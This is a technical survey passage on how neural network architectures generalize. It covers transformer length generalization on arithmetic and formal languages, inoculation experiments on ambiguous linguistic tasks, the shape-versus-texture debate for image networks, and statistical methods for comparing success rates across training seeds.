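| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits | 1.0× |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits | 1.25× |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits | 1.5× |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits | 2.5× |

The networks trained on shorter numbers had more examples, so a shortage of data can't explain their failure. An experimenter who trained only on 10-digit numbers could have concluded that this architecture never generalizes to longer ones.

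Making the network larger had no consistent effect. A network with 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit addition and beat one with 268 million. But these comparisons use each network's best of five runs, and the runs varied so much that the ranking could be partly luck.

### Three sets of weights and five data orders

Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks with the full system on the same examples in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss within 10,000 steps and perfectly added numbers of the lengths they were trained on. On 100-digit numbers, their accuracy ranged from near zero to nearly perfect and changed considerably between checkpoints. Stronger weight decay made success slightly more likely but didn't remove the variation, and heavy dropout made generalization much worse.

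Zhou and colleagues then crossed three sets of initial weights with five data orders, for 15 runs. Results varied across data orders even when the initial weights were the same, and some initial weights did well whatever the order, so both sources of randomness matter. They suggest that the initial weights that did well were "lucky" starting points.

Three sets of weights are too few to establish this. Suppose every run had a 70% chance of success, whatever its initial weights. A given set would then succeed with all five orders about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and at least one of three sets would do so 42% of the time. If the chance of success were 50%, the 42% would fall to 9%. A larger grid, like the 25 by 25 design of Dodge and colleagues, would distinguish the effect of initial weights from chance much better.

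The scoring also exaggerates some differences between runs, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a network that gets 99.9% of digits right will get about 90% of 101-digit answers right (0.999¹⁰¹), while one that gets 99% of digits right will get about 36%. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Many of the networks may therefore have learned much the same procedure and carried it out with different reliability. Digit accuracy would show which networks had learned something else.

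Networks with encodings other than FIRE also often ended their answers too early. Most text-generating networks learn to end an answer with a special end-of-sequence token. In 2020, Newman and colleagues trained networks with and without this token and made both continue to the correct length at test time. On a bracket-closing task, the networks trained without the token generalized well to sequences ten times as long as those in training, and much better than the networks trained with it. Learning when to stop had apparently led the networks trained with the token to track length in a way that did not extend to longer sequences.

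### Transfer from related tasks

The other tasks in the training data can also determine whether a transformer generalizes to longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, transformers that learned only to add reversed numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When they also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, they could often add 32-digit numbers. The same happened with copying strings and solving mazes when the networks also trained on a related task with longer inputs.

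The longer task had to involve a procedure similar to addition, because familiarity with the later positions was not enough. When the researchers replaced subtraction with a task that used the same layout as addition but only required copying the first number, the networks saw inputs just as long but did not get better at adding longer numbers. In most cases, transfer was stronger when the two tasks relied on the same attention heads.

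Transfer was unreliable across five seeds. The training data stayed the same, so the variation came from the initial weights. Transfer worked best when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code had a similar benefit. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on addition and mazes. Checkpoints from later in pretraining generalized better to longer inputs, even though the mazes used tokens that the model had never seen. Pretraining can therefore confound comparisons of architectures in studies of length generalization, as it does on the grammar tasks.

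### A ranking of architectures on formal languages

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) is one of the broadest comparisons of architectures on inputs longer than those seen in training. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies tasks by the memory they require. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states, context-free tasks may need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, and context-sensitive tasks may need a tape, where every item is accessible. Delétang and colleagues trained five architectures on the 15 tasks that Ruoss and colleagues later used, with the same limits of 40 tokens in training and 500 in testing.

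Two of the architectures were recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if the best run averaged at least 90% accuracy on the longer inputs. The last column applies the same threshold to the mean over seeds.

| Architecture | Runs per task | Tasks solved by the best run | Tasks with a mean of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 30 | 4 | 4 |
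| LSTM | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| Recurrent network with stack | 30 | 7 | 6 |
| Recurrent network with tape | 180 | 11 | 6 |
| Transformer | 150 | 2 | 0 |

The tape network is clearly ahead when scored by best run, but ties with the stack network when scored by mean. On a stack manipulation task, both reached 100% in their best runs, but the tape network averaged 67% and the stack network 94%. Delétang and colleagues used the best run because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn a task at all, not what it usually learns.

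On the missing-symbol task, the tape network averaged 66.1%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Three perfect runs and seven near 52% would give almost exactly these figures. If the runs split this way, the architecture can solve the task but fails in most runs.

Delétang and colleagues also gave the tape network two features that the other networks lacked. They added blank tokens to its input to give it time to compute, and they let it jump along the tape by exactly the length of the input. These features suit tasks such as duplicating a string, so its success there reflects the whole design and doesn't show how much the tape contributes by itself. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain its lead on string duplication, because the stack network's ten seeds averaged 51.6% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

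Neither digit order nor difficulty deciding when to stop can explain the results. The binary numbers were already reversed, and every network received one blank token for each symbol of the answer, which set the output length.

The transformer ranked low partly because of its positional encoding. Delétang and colleagues tried five options, including none, and suspected that unfamiliar positions were causing the failures. When Ruoss and colleagues randomized the positions, the best run solved four tasks instead of two, adding string reversal and the missing-symbol task. They also trained for two million steps instead of one million, but the standard encodings scored about the same as before, so the longer training doesn't explain the gain.

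### Which claims survive a change of format

Claims that transformers can't add numbers or reverse strings longer than those in training have not held up, because the failures depended on the format or the positional encoding. The difference between transformers and recurrent networks on regular tasks has held up better. When deciding whether a string has an even number of b's, simple recurrent networks averaged 95.5% accuracy on longer strings, and their best run was perfect. The best of 330 transformer runs, across 11 encodings, reached 52.6%. The order of the symbols doesn't affect the answer, so a better positional encoding isn't an obvious remedy. However, these transformers had to answer immediately, so the result may not apply to ones that can write out intermediate steps.

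Delétang and colleagues found a likely cause in a related task, which requires counting moves around a circle of five places. The transformer gave equal attention to every move of a given type, and attention weights must sum to one, so it calculated the share of moves of each type rather than the number. One extra move changes that share by 0.025 in a 40-token input, but by only 0.002 in a 500-token input. As inputs got longer, the internal representations of different answers moved closer together until the network could no longer separate them.

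Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, tested attention without any influence from position. They trained one-layer transformers on inputs of up to 16 items, using tasks in which item order did not matter. The table gives average accuracy over 100 seeds on two of these tasks, finding the largest item and looking up a value in a dictionary.

| Items in the input | Largest item | Largest item, with normalization | Dictionary | Dictionary, with normalization |
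|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 128 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to attention averaging its inputs. With more items, the averages vary less from one input to another, so the next layer receives values unlike those it trained on. Normalization, which rescales these values, gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Their networks were much simpler than practical transformers, but they show that accuracy can fall without positional encoding. The decline was gradual, and accuracy was still at least 94% at eight times the training length. A transformer that fails completely just beyond its training length probably has another problem, and its input format and positional encoding are the first things to check.

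## Ambiguous training data and inoculation

Changing the input format can let a network succeed at a task it had seemed unable to learn. Tests of which rule a network prefers can mislead in a similar way, since the network may follow one rule only because it can't detect the feature the other rule needs. Experimenters can check for this by first testing whether the network can learn each feature by itself.

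### Building an ambiguous task

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces 20 tasks in which a network labels English sentences 1 or 0. Each task pairs a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In the task below, the linguistic feature is a main verb ending in "-ing" and the surface feature is the word "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
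|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |
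| Template check | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | Yes | Yes | 1 |

As in question formation, the two features agree in every training sentence and disagree in every test sentence, where the correct label follows the linguistic feature. But each task is used alone, without a copying task whose centre-embedded sentences could favour one rule.

The test sentences also use different templates from the training sentences, so a network can't succeed by recognizing a familiar sentence pattern. But the unfamiliar templates might confuse the network. The template check tests for this by using the test templates while keeping the two features in agreement. A network that has learned either rule should do well on this check. If it does badly, its test score isn't good evidence of a preference for either rule.

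The last step is to add control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the label. Warstadt and colleagues made nine, one for each feature. The four linguistic features were an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb in "-ing", and a grammatical construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The five surface features were the sentence's length, whether it began with "the", whether it contained "the", whether "the" came before "a", and whether it was capitalized like a title. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives the 20 ambiguous tasks. They dropped another candidate feature, whether a sentence contained two words of opposite meaning, because only one of their networks could learn it even in a control task.

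### When a preference score misleads

Warstadt and colleagues scored preference with the Matthews correlation between a network's answers and the test labels:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences that the network correctly labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly labels 1 and 0. The score is 1 if the network always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. If the test set has 100 sentences of each label and the network labels 80 of each correctly, the score is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.6.

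A score near zero may mean that the network is guessing or that it combines the two features.

Unequal difficulty also distorts the score. Suppose a network always detects "the" but classifies the main verb correctly in only 85% of sentences. If it relied entirely on the verb, it would score 0.7, the same as a network that detects both features perfectly but follows "the" in 15% of sentences. The training data would also no longer be ambiguous for this network, because a rule based on its faulty detection of the verb would give the wrong label 15% of the time, while a rule based on "the" would always be right. Training would therefore favour "the" even if the network had no other reason to prefer it.

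Control tasks identify the worst cases. Warstadt and colleagues excluded a network's results on any task involving a feature if the network scored below 0.7 on that feature's control. But the network in the example scored exactly 0.7, so it would pass. It is therefore safer to report the control scores beside the preference scores, and to be cautious about comparisons where one feature was much easier to learn.

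### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith introduced inoculation in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) to find out why networks fail on test sets that, like HANS, are designed to expose weaknesses. They trained each network on its original data, continued training it on a small number of examples from the difficult set, and then tested it on both kinds of data.

They tried this with two natural language inference networks, the LSTM-based ESIM and a simpler one based on attention. The results fell into three groups:

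| Difficult set | Effect of inoculation | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra overlapping words; extra negations | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's performance gap, and it still did well on the original test | The original training data lacked variety |
| Spelling errors; very long premises | Little change on either test | The network itself has a weakness |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and the other network with 750, but both became worse on the original test | The two data sets conflict in some way |

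The 100 examples in the first row were less than 0.03% of the original training set. Without the inoculation experiment, a reader might have attributed ESIM's failure there to a limit of its architecture.

The numerical result shows how inoculation can mislead. A network is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label over 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the set's hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Inoculation can therefore teach a network a shortcut specific to the added examples. Warstadt and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on templates absent from the added examples.

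A failure of inoculation is also weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Liu and colleagues used early stopping on the original data, with a patience of five passes, so the extra training may have ended before a network had adapted to the spelling errors.

### How pretraining changes the preference

Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training set with disambiguating examples, so the network saw both kinds from the start. In a training set of 10,000, that is 10, 30 or 100 examples.

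They tested RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, after pretraining it on 1 million to 1 billion words from Wikipedia and books. They used three networks for each amount of text and added the publicly available RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each of the 13 networks on the nine control tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks at four inoculation rates, using three learning rates in each case, for a total of 3,471 runs.

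| Pretraining words | Preference without inoculation | Examples needed for the linguistic rule to begin to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | The change was still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Often linguistic, but still surface much of the time | Under way with none |

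Most networks did almost perfectly on the controls, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction poorly. Networks could therefore detect most of the linguistic features after little pretraining, but needed far more text before they generalized using those features rather than surface ones.

The pair of features also mattered. Most networks preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length without any inoculation, but strongly preferred capitalization to the linguistic features. For capitalization versus irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating examples, while the networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. With enough inoculation, the networks pretrained on 1 million words abandoned capitalization but still didn't learn the verb rule. Experimenters should therefore measure separately whether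 a network abandons one rule and whether it learns the other.

The overall trend is convincing, but the results at the two ends of the table are less certain. The 1-million-word networks had 45 million weights and all the others had 125 million, so their smaller size could explain part of their surface preference. RoBERTa-base trained on more text than the others, but that text also included news, web pages and stories, and there was only one such network. The three networks at each of the other amounts of text also differed in batch size or number of training steps, so their spread doesn't measure seed variance. Excluding failed controls also means the averages for different amounts of text don't cover exactly the same tasks.

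### Extractability and evidence

Pretraining can make a feature available without making a network use it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why a fine-tuned network often ignores grammatical structure when making decisions, even though simple classifiers can decode that structure from the pretrained network's internal representations.

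They found that a feature's extractability (how easily it can be decoded after pretraining) and the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data together predict how much it influences the network's decisions. Disambiguating examples increase that evidence. The network may need few or no such examples to prefer a structural feature that is as easy to extract as the identity of a word, but many if the feature is much harder to extract.

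This explains the table above more precisely. Passing a control task shows only that a network can learn a feature when nothing competes with it. A network can pass the control tasks for two features that still differ greatly in extractability, and more pretraining may narrow the difference. In the earlier formula for the success rate, Φ((b + s)/σ), relative extractability would contribute to the bias b and disambiguating examples to the support s.

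Lovering and colleagues say they had not shown that extractability causes the preference. One could test this by first training a network on parsing, to make grammatical features easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer disambiguating examples on the ambiguous task. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that extractability also matters when fine-tuning uses rewards instead of labelled examples.

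The ambiguous design also works without changing the model's weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) placed ambiguous examples in the prompts of two versions of GPT-3. On sentence pairs from MNLI, the original version tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use entailment. Both versions generally preferred sentiment to features such as sentence length, and neither showed a clear preference on a set of online comments.

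### Comparing architectures at several inoculation rates

Two architectures can look identical if an experimenter tests only the ends of the range. In the invented results below, each architecture is trained on 10,000 examples, and each score is the share of runs that learn the linguistic rule.

| Inoculation rate | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguating examples | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
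| Architecture A | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Architecture B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Neither architecture ever learns the linguistic rule at 0%, and both always learn it at 1%. Between 0% and 1%, their success rates differ by up to 80 percentage points. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives the number of examples at which half the runs succeed as √(10 × 30) ≈ 17 for A and √(30 × 60) ≈ 42 for B, so B needs about two and a half times as many.

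A small pilot experiment can show where the success rate changes fastest, and the inoculation rates tested should be closest together there. If both architectures learn the linguistic rule at 0%, the experimenter can instead add examples that support the surface rule and measure how many it takes to reverse the preference.

Inoculation rates alone are not comparable between data sets, because a network may respond to the number of disambiguating examples as well as to their share. A rate of 0.1% means 10 examples in a set of 10,000 but 100 in a set of 100,000. The number of passes also matters, because it determines how often the network sees each example. Warstadt and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples for five passes in batches of 16, or 3,125 batches. Ten disambiguating examples would therefore appear 50 times, in at most 1.6% of the batches.

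When there are only ten disambiguating examples, their content can also affect the result. Giving both architectures the same ten removes one difference between them, but only repeating the experiment with other sets of ten can show that the result doesn't depend on which ten were chosen. The number should be fixed in advance, because if each example had an independent 0.1% chance of being disambiguating, the count would have a standard deviation of about three, which is large compared with ten.

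### Texture bias in image networks

The longest dispute over a test of this kind concerns whether convolutional networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually indicate the same object, since a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separated them with a program that redraws one image in the style of another. One of the paper's cue-conflict images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

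They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, using only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaced each image's texture. The network's shape bias rose to 81%. The architecture was the same, so convolution does not force a network to rely on texture. They also found that networks that could combine information only within 9-by-9-pixel patches still placed the right answer among their top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using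 an object's overall shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two convolutional networks to classify images with conflicting shapes and textures, either by shape alone or by texture alone. These tasks are in effect controls. The cleanest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and one of them also learned it faster and from fewer examples.

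Hermann and colleagues next changed the augmentation. The usual recipe uses random crops that may contain as little as 8% of an image and so can cut off most of an object's outline. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
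| Colour changes, blur and noise on half the images | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| The same changes on three quarters of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the training recipe changed the shape bias by 43 points. With the usual crops, shape bias ranged only from 11.2% to 28.2% across the four convolutional architectures tested, and replacing convolution with attention made no substantial difference. The larger shape bias came with lower accuracy on ImageNet, so the standard recipe may favour texture partly because texture helps on that data set.

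The measured bias also varies between studies of the same architecture. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a shape bias of 42.9% in the first study and 28.2% in the second. That difference is about as large as the range across all four architectures in the second study, and it may come from differences in training or scoring.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the cue-conflict images were not a fair test of shape against texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape, and it often contained colours and fragments of outlines. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which could have encouraged them to choose by shape.

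They proposed measuring how much accuracy a network keeps when one cue is weakened. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

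| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP pretraining | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The newer training recipe from *ResNet strikes back* removed most of the difference between ResNet-50 and the standard vision transformer, much as matching recipes did in the robustness comparisons. ResNet-50 also relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

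These results are compatible with those of Geirhos and colleagues. A network that can recognize 90% of objects from either shape or texture alone, but classifies by texture whenever the two disagree, would have a shape bias of zero, yet removing texture would reduce its accuracy only slightly. Shape bias measures which cue the network uses when the two conflict, while removing a cue measures how much the network depends on it.

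However, the treatments in the second test were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, 6 by 6 shuffling reduced shape information to 18% of its original level, while smoothing reduced texture information only to 52%. Accuracy might have fallen more after shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the information it targeted. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges, and that some modern training recipes include augmentations that resemble shuffling.

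### Replies in 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalize the damage. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the variation between categories divided by the variation within them. The damage done by a treatment is

1 − J_treated / J_original.

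If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from weakened texture than from weakened shape, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

But Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments. They used ordinary blur to weaken texture and a smooth distortion of the image to weaken shape. At one representative setting of each, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, even without matching the damage. The new treatments may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blur also removes more shape information than the edge-preserving filter did, so some of the loss they attribute to texture could come from shape. Applying matching to the original treatments would isolate its effect.

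Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the cue-conflict images and found many of them hard to recognize. People's agreement about the texture category was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape correctly for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. A ratio calculated from so few correct answers is weak evidence of how networks treat ordinary photographs.

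The ratio also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore score each cue separately by averaging 1/r over images, where r is the position of the cue's correct label in the network's ranking of all the labels. A label ranked second contributes 0.5, and one ranked hundredth 0.01.

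They also built a new set of images that show shape or texture in a purer form. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49, almost neutral, with the new images and score. Both people and networks recognize the new images much more often, which makes the new result easier to interpret in one respect. But the shapes come from categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the textures from categories with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so the balance between the two scores depends on which categories the designers chose. Recognizing each cue by itself is also different from choosing between them.

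The evidence supports only the claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the usual crops tend to choose texture on the original cue-conflict images. Changing only the training images or the augmentation was enough to reverse that tendency, so attributing it to convolution is much harder to justify. Some researchers still treat texture bias as a settled property of convolutional networks. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) describes it as a strong inductive bias and adds a component to ResNet-50 that reduces it from 55.11% to 29.73% on images with conflicting cues.

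## Seed counts and statistics for comparing architectures

Even a well-matched comparison of two architectures can mislead if the researcher trains too few networks or summarizes the runs badly. Runs that learn different rules often score near 0% or near 100%, and their average may describe none of them. This happened when Boesch and Wee trained a two-layer recurrent network to read four key-value pairs and a stretch of irrelevant tokens, then return the value for one key. They compared two training methods with ten seeds each. In the first, the network looked up four keys in every sequence instead of one. In the second, it looked up one key, but the irrelevant stretch varied in length.

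| Training method | Scores of the ten runs, in order of size | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lookups | 0.02 (nine runs), 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Varied stretch | 0.06, 0.13, 0.58, 0.82, 0.92, 1.00 (five runs) | 0.75 | 0.37 |

No run with the first method scored near 0.12. With the second, one standard deviation above the mean is 1.12, an impossible score. For results like these, it is better to publish every score and the success rate across seeds. Boesch and Wee counted a run as successful if it scored above 0.8, which gives 1 success in 10 for the first method and 7 in 10 for the second.

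### How precisely a few runs measure a success rate

If an architecture learns a rule in 30% of runs, the probability of seeing no successes in five runs is 0.7⁵, or 0.17. About one in six researchers who trained five networks would therefore see only failures. To find out which success rates are compatible with n failures in a row, we can look for the rate p at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

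(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failures | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% bound on the success rate | 63% | 45% | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The same bounds apply in reverse when every run succeeds. Five successes in five runs show only that the true success rate is probably above 55%. A larger number of runs gives a tighter bound. When Qin and colleagues removed the copying task, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule, so the true success rate in that condition is probably below about 6%.

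When some runs succeed and others fail, an exact binomial calculation gives a two-sided 95% interval for the success rate. The interval runs from 0.3% to 45% for 1 success in 10 runs, and from 35% to 93% for 7 in 10. It is narrower, from 59% to 78%, for Kharitonov and Chaabouni's 69 successes in 100 transformer runs.

### Comparing two success rates

Fisher's exact test compares two success rates without assuming large samples. Boesch and Wee's 20 runs had eight successes in total. If the training method made no difference, every way of distributing those eight successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. There are 125,970 ways. In 1,200 of them the first method gets exactly one success, and in 45 it gets none, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

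(1,200 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 0.01.

Doubling this to include equally large differences in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.02. The runs here compare training methods for one architecture, but the calculation is the same for two architectures.

The result depends on the threshold for success. One of the seven successful runs scored 0.82, so the threshold of 0.9 that Boesch and Wee use elsewhere in the same preprint would leave six successes and raise p to 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 would give eight successes and a p of 0.005. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could therefore make the difference look strong or doubtful.

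With three seeds per method, even three successes against none gives a p-value of 0.10, so no outcome could have given one below 0.05. The first three scores that Boesch and Wee list for each method include one success for one method and none for the other. If the true success rates were 70% and 10%, the worse method would match or beat the better one about 9% of the time with three seeds each. With ten seeds each, the difference would be significant only about two thirds of the time.

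Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. In a harder version of the task, the irrelevant stretch reused the same keys with new values. A network that read the sequence in both directions succeeded with 3 of 10 seeds, and one that read it only forwards succeeded with 1 of 10 (p = 0.58). If those were the true rates, a researcher would need about 70 seeds per network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

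### Scores that vary by degree

Turning scores into successes and failures discards useful information when the scores don't fall into clusters. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the effect on a task in which a network moves around a small grid, sees only what is in front of it, and must pick up a red ball. The study trained an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron, which has no memory, with 30 seeds each. About ten seeds were enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in final success, but about 100 were needed when each run was classified only as having learned the task or not.

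The verdict depended on whether a run passed a threshold at two successive checks. Each check covered only 32 maps, and the networks chose their actions partly at random. As a result, 76% of the variance in the verdict came from randomness in testing, and the rest came from differences between trained networks. Testing each network more often would reduce this noise and take much less compute than training more networks. The noise would already be small on a grammar test with 10,000 items and fixed answers.

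For average scores, the number of runs per architecture needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d is roughly

n = 7.85 × V / d²,

where V is the variance of the difference between one run of each architecture. Suppose both architectures varied as much as BERT did on subject-object swaps, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If their runs are independent, V is 2 × 17² = 578, so detecting a 10-point difference takes 46 runs of each and a 5-point difference takes 182.

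*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the standard deviation from a pilot of about ten seeds before applying this kind of formula. However, an estimate from ten seeds is rough. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be up to 1.8 times the estimate, and the study would then need more than three times as many runs as planned.

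### Best-run reporting

Researchers sometimes report only the best run of each architecture, which favours architectures with more variable scores or more runs. The table shows the expected best score for architectures that all average 50%, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Standard deviation | Best of 5 runs | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| 15 points | 67% | 73% | 81% |

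If two architectures are equally good, one with the larger spread and 30 runs would appear to beat one with the smaller spread and 5 runs by 25 points. As with tuning trials, the number of runs also matters when each run either succeeds or fails. If 10% of runs succeed, 5 runs have a 41% chance of including a success and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Delétang and colleagues ranked architectures by their best run, but gave the tape network six times as many runs as the stack network.

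Boesch and Wee tested decay on 32-pair recall over 20 seeds, and the average scores with and without decay hardly differed. The best run scored 0.93 without decay and 0.80 with it, while the worst scored 0.09 without decay and 0.30 with it. Reporting only the best runs would make decay look harmful, and reporting only the worst would make it look helpful.

The best run is still enough to show what an architecture can learn. In the experiment on irrelevant tokens, one run with four lookups scored 1.00, so the network could learn the task without a varied stretch, though it rarely did.

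### When seeds can be paired

If two runs share some of their randomness, comparing them with each other can remove part of the noise. For n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two architectures' scores and ρ is the correlation between paired runs. If the standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of seeds. If ρ is zero, it gains nothing.

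Pairing works best when both runs start from the same weights. Sellam and colleagues further trained each of their 25 pretrained BERTs on sentences with swapped gendered pronouns, to weaken its associations between occupations and gender. They measured bias as the correlation between these associations and employment statistics. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the original networks and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. These ranges overlap, but comparing each network with its earlier version showed an average reduction of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

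Sharing a seed doesn't pair the initial weights of different architectures, because the weights usually differ in number and shape. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the same applies to two sizes of one architecture. Reveron-Fonseca paired his LSTM and perceptron by seed, but the LSTM had 11,367 weights and the perceptron 2,919. The two networks in each pair did share the order of the training maps.

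Different architectures can also share the order of training examples or the choice of training data, but using the same seed doesn't guarantee this. In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), the program sets the seed once, before it creates the network and loads the data. This pairs the runs properly because the methods being compared all train the same network. But a larger network would draw more random numbers for its initial weights, so the same seed could produce a different order of examples. Using a separate seed for the data avoids this.

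Sharing the training data between architectures may help more than sharing the order of examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs per source on each of five tasks. Resampling the data generally caused more than twice as much variance in test scores as changing the initial weights, and changing the order of examples caused about as much as changing the weights. These scores came from ordinary tests, so the proportions may differ in experiments that measure which rule a network learns. The result also suggests that running many seeds on one training set can understate the uncertainty about how an architecture would behave on another sample of the same data.

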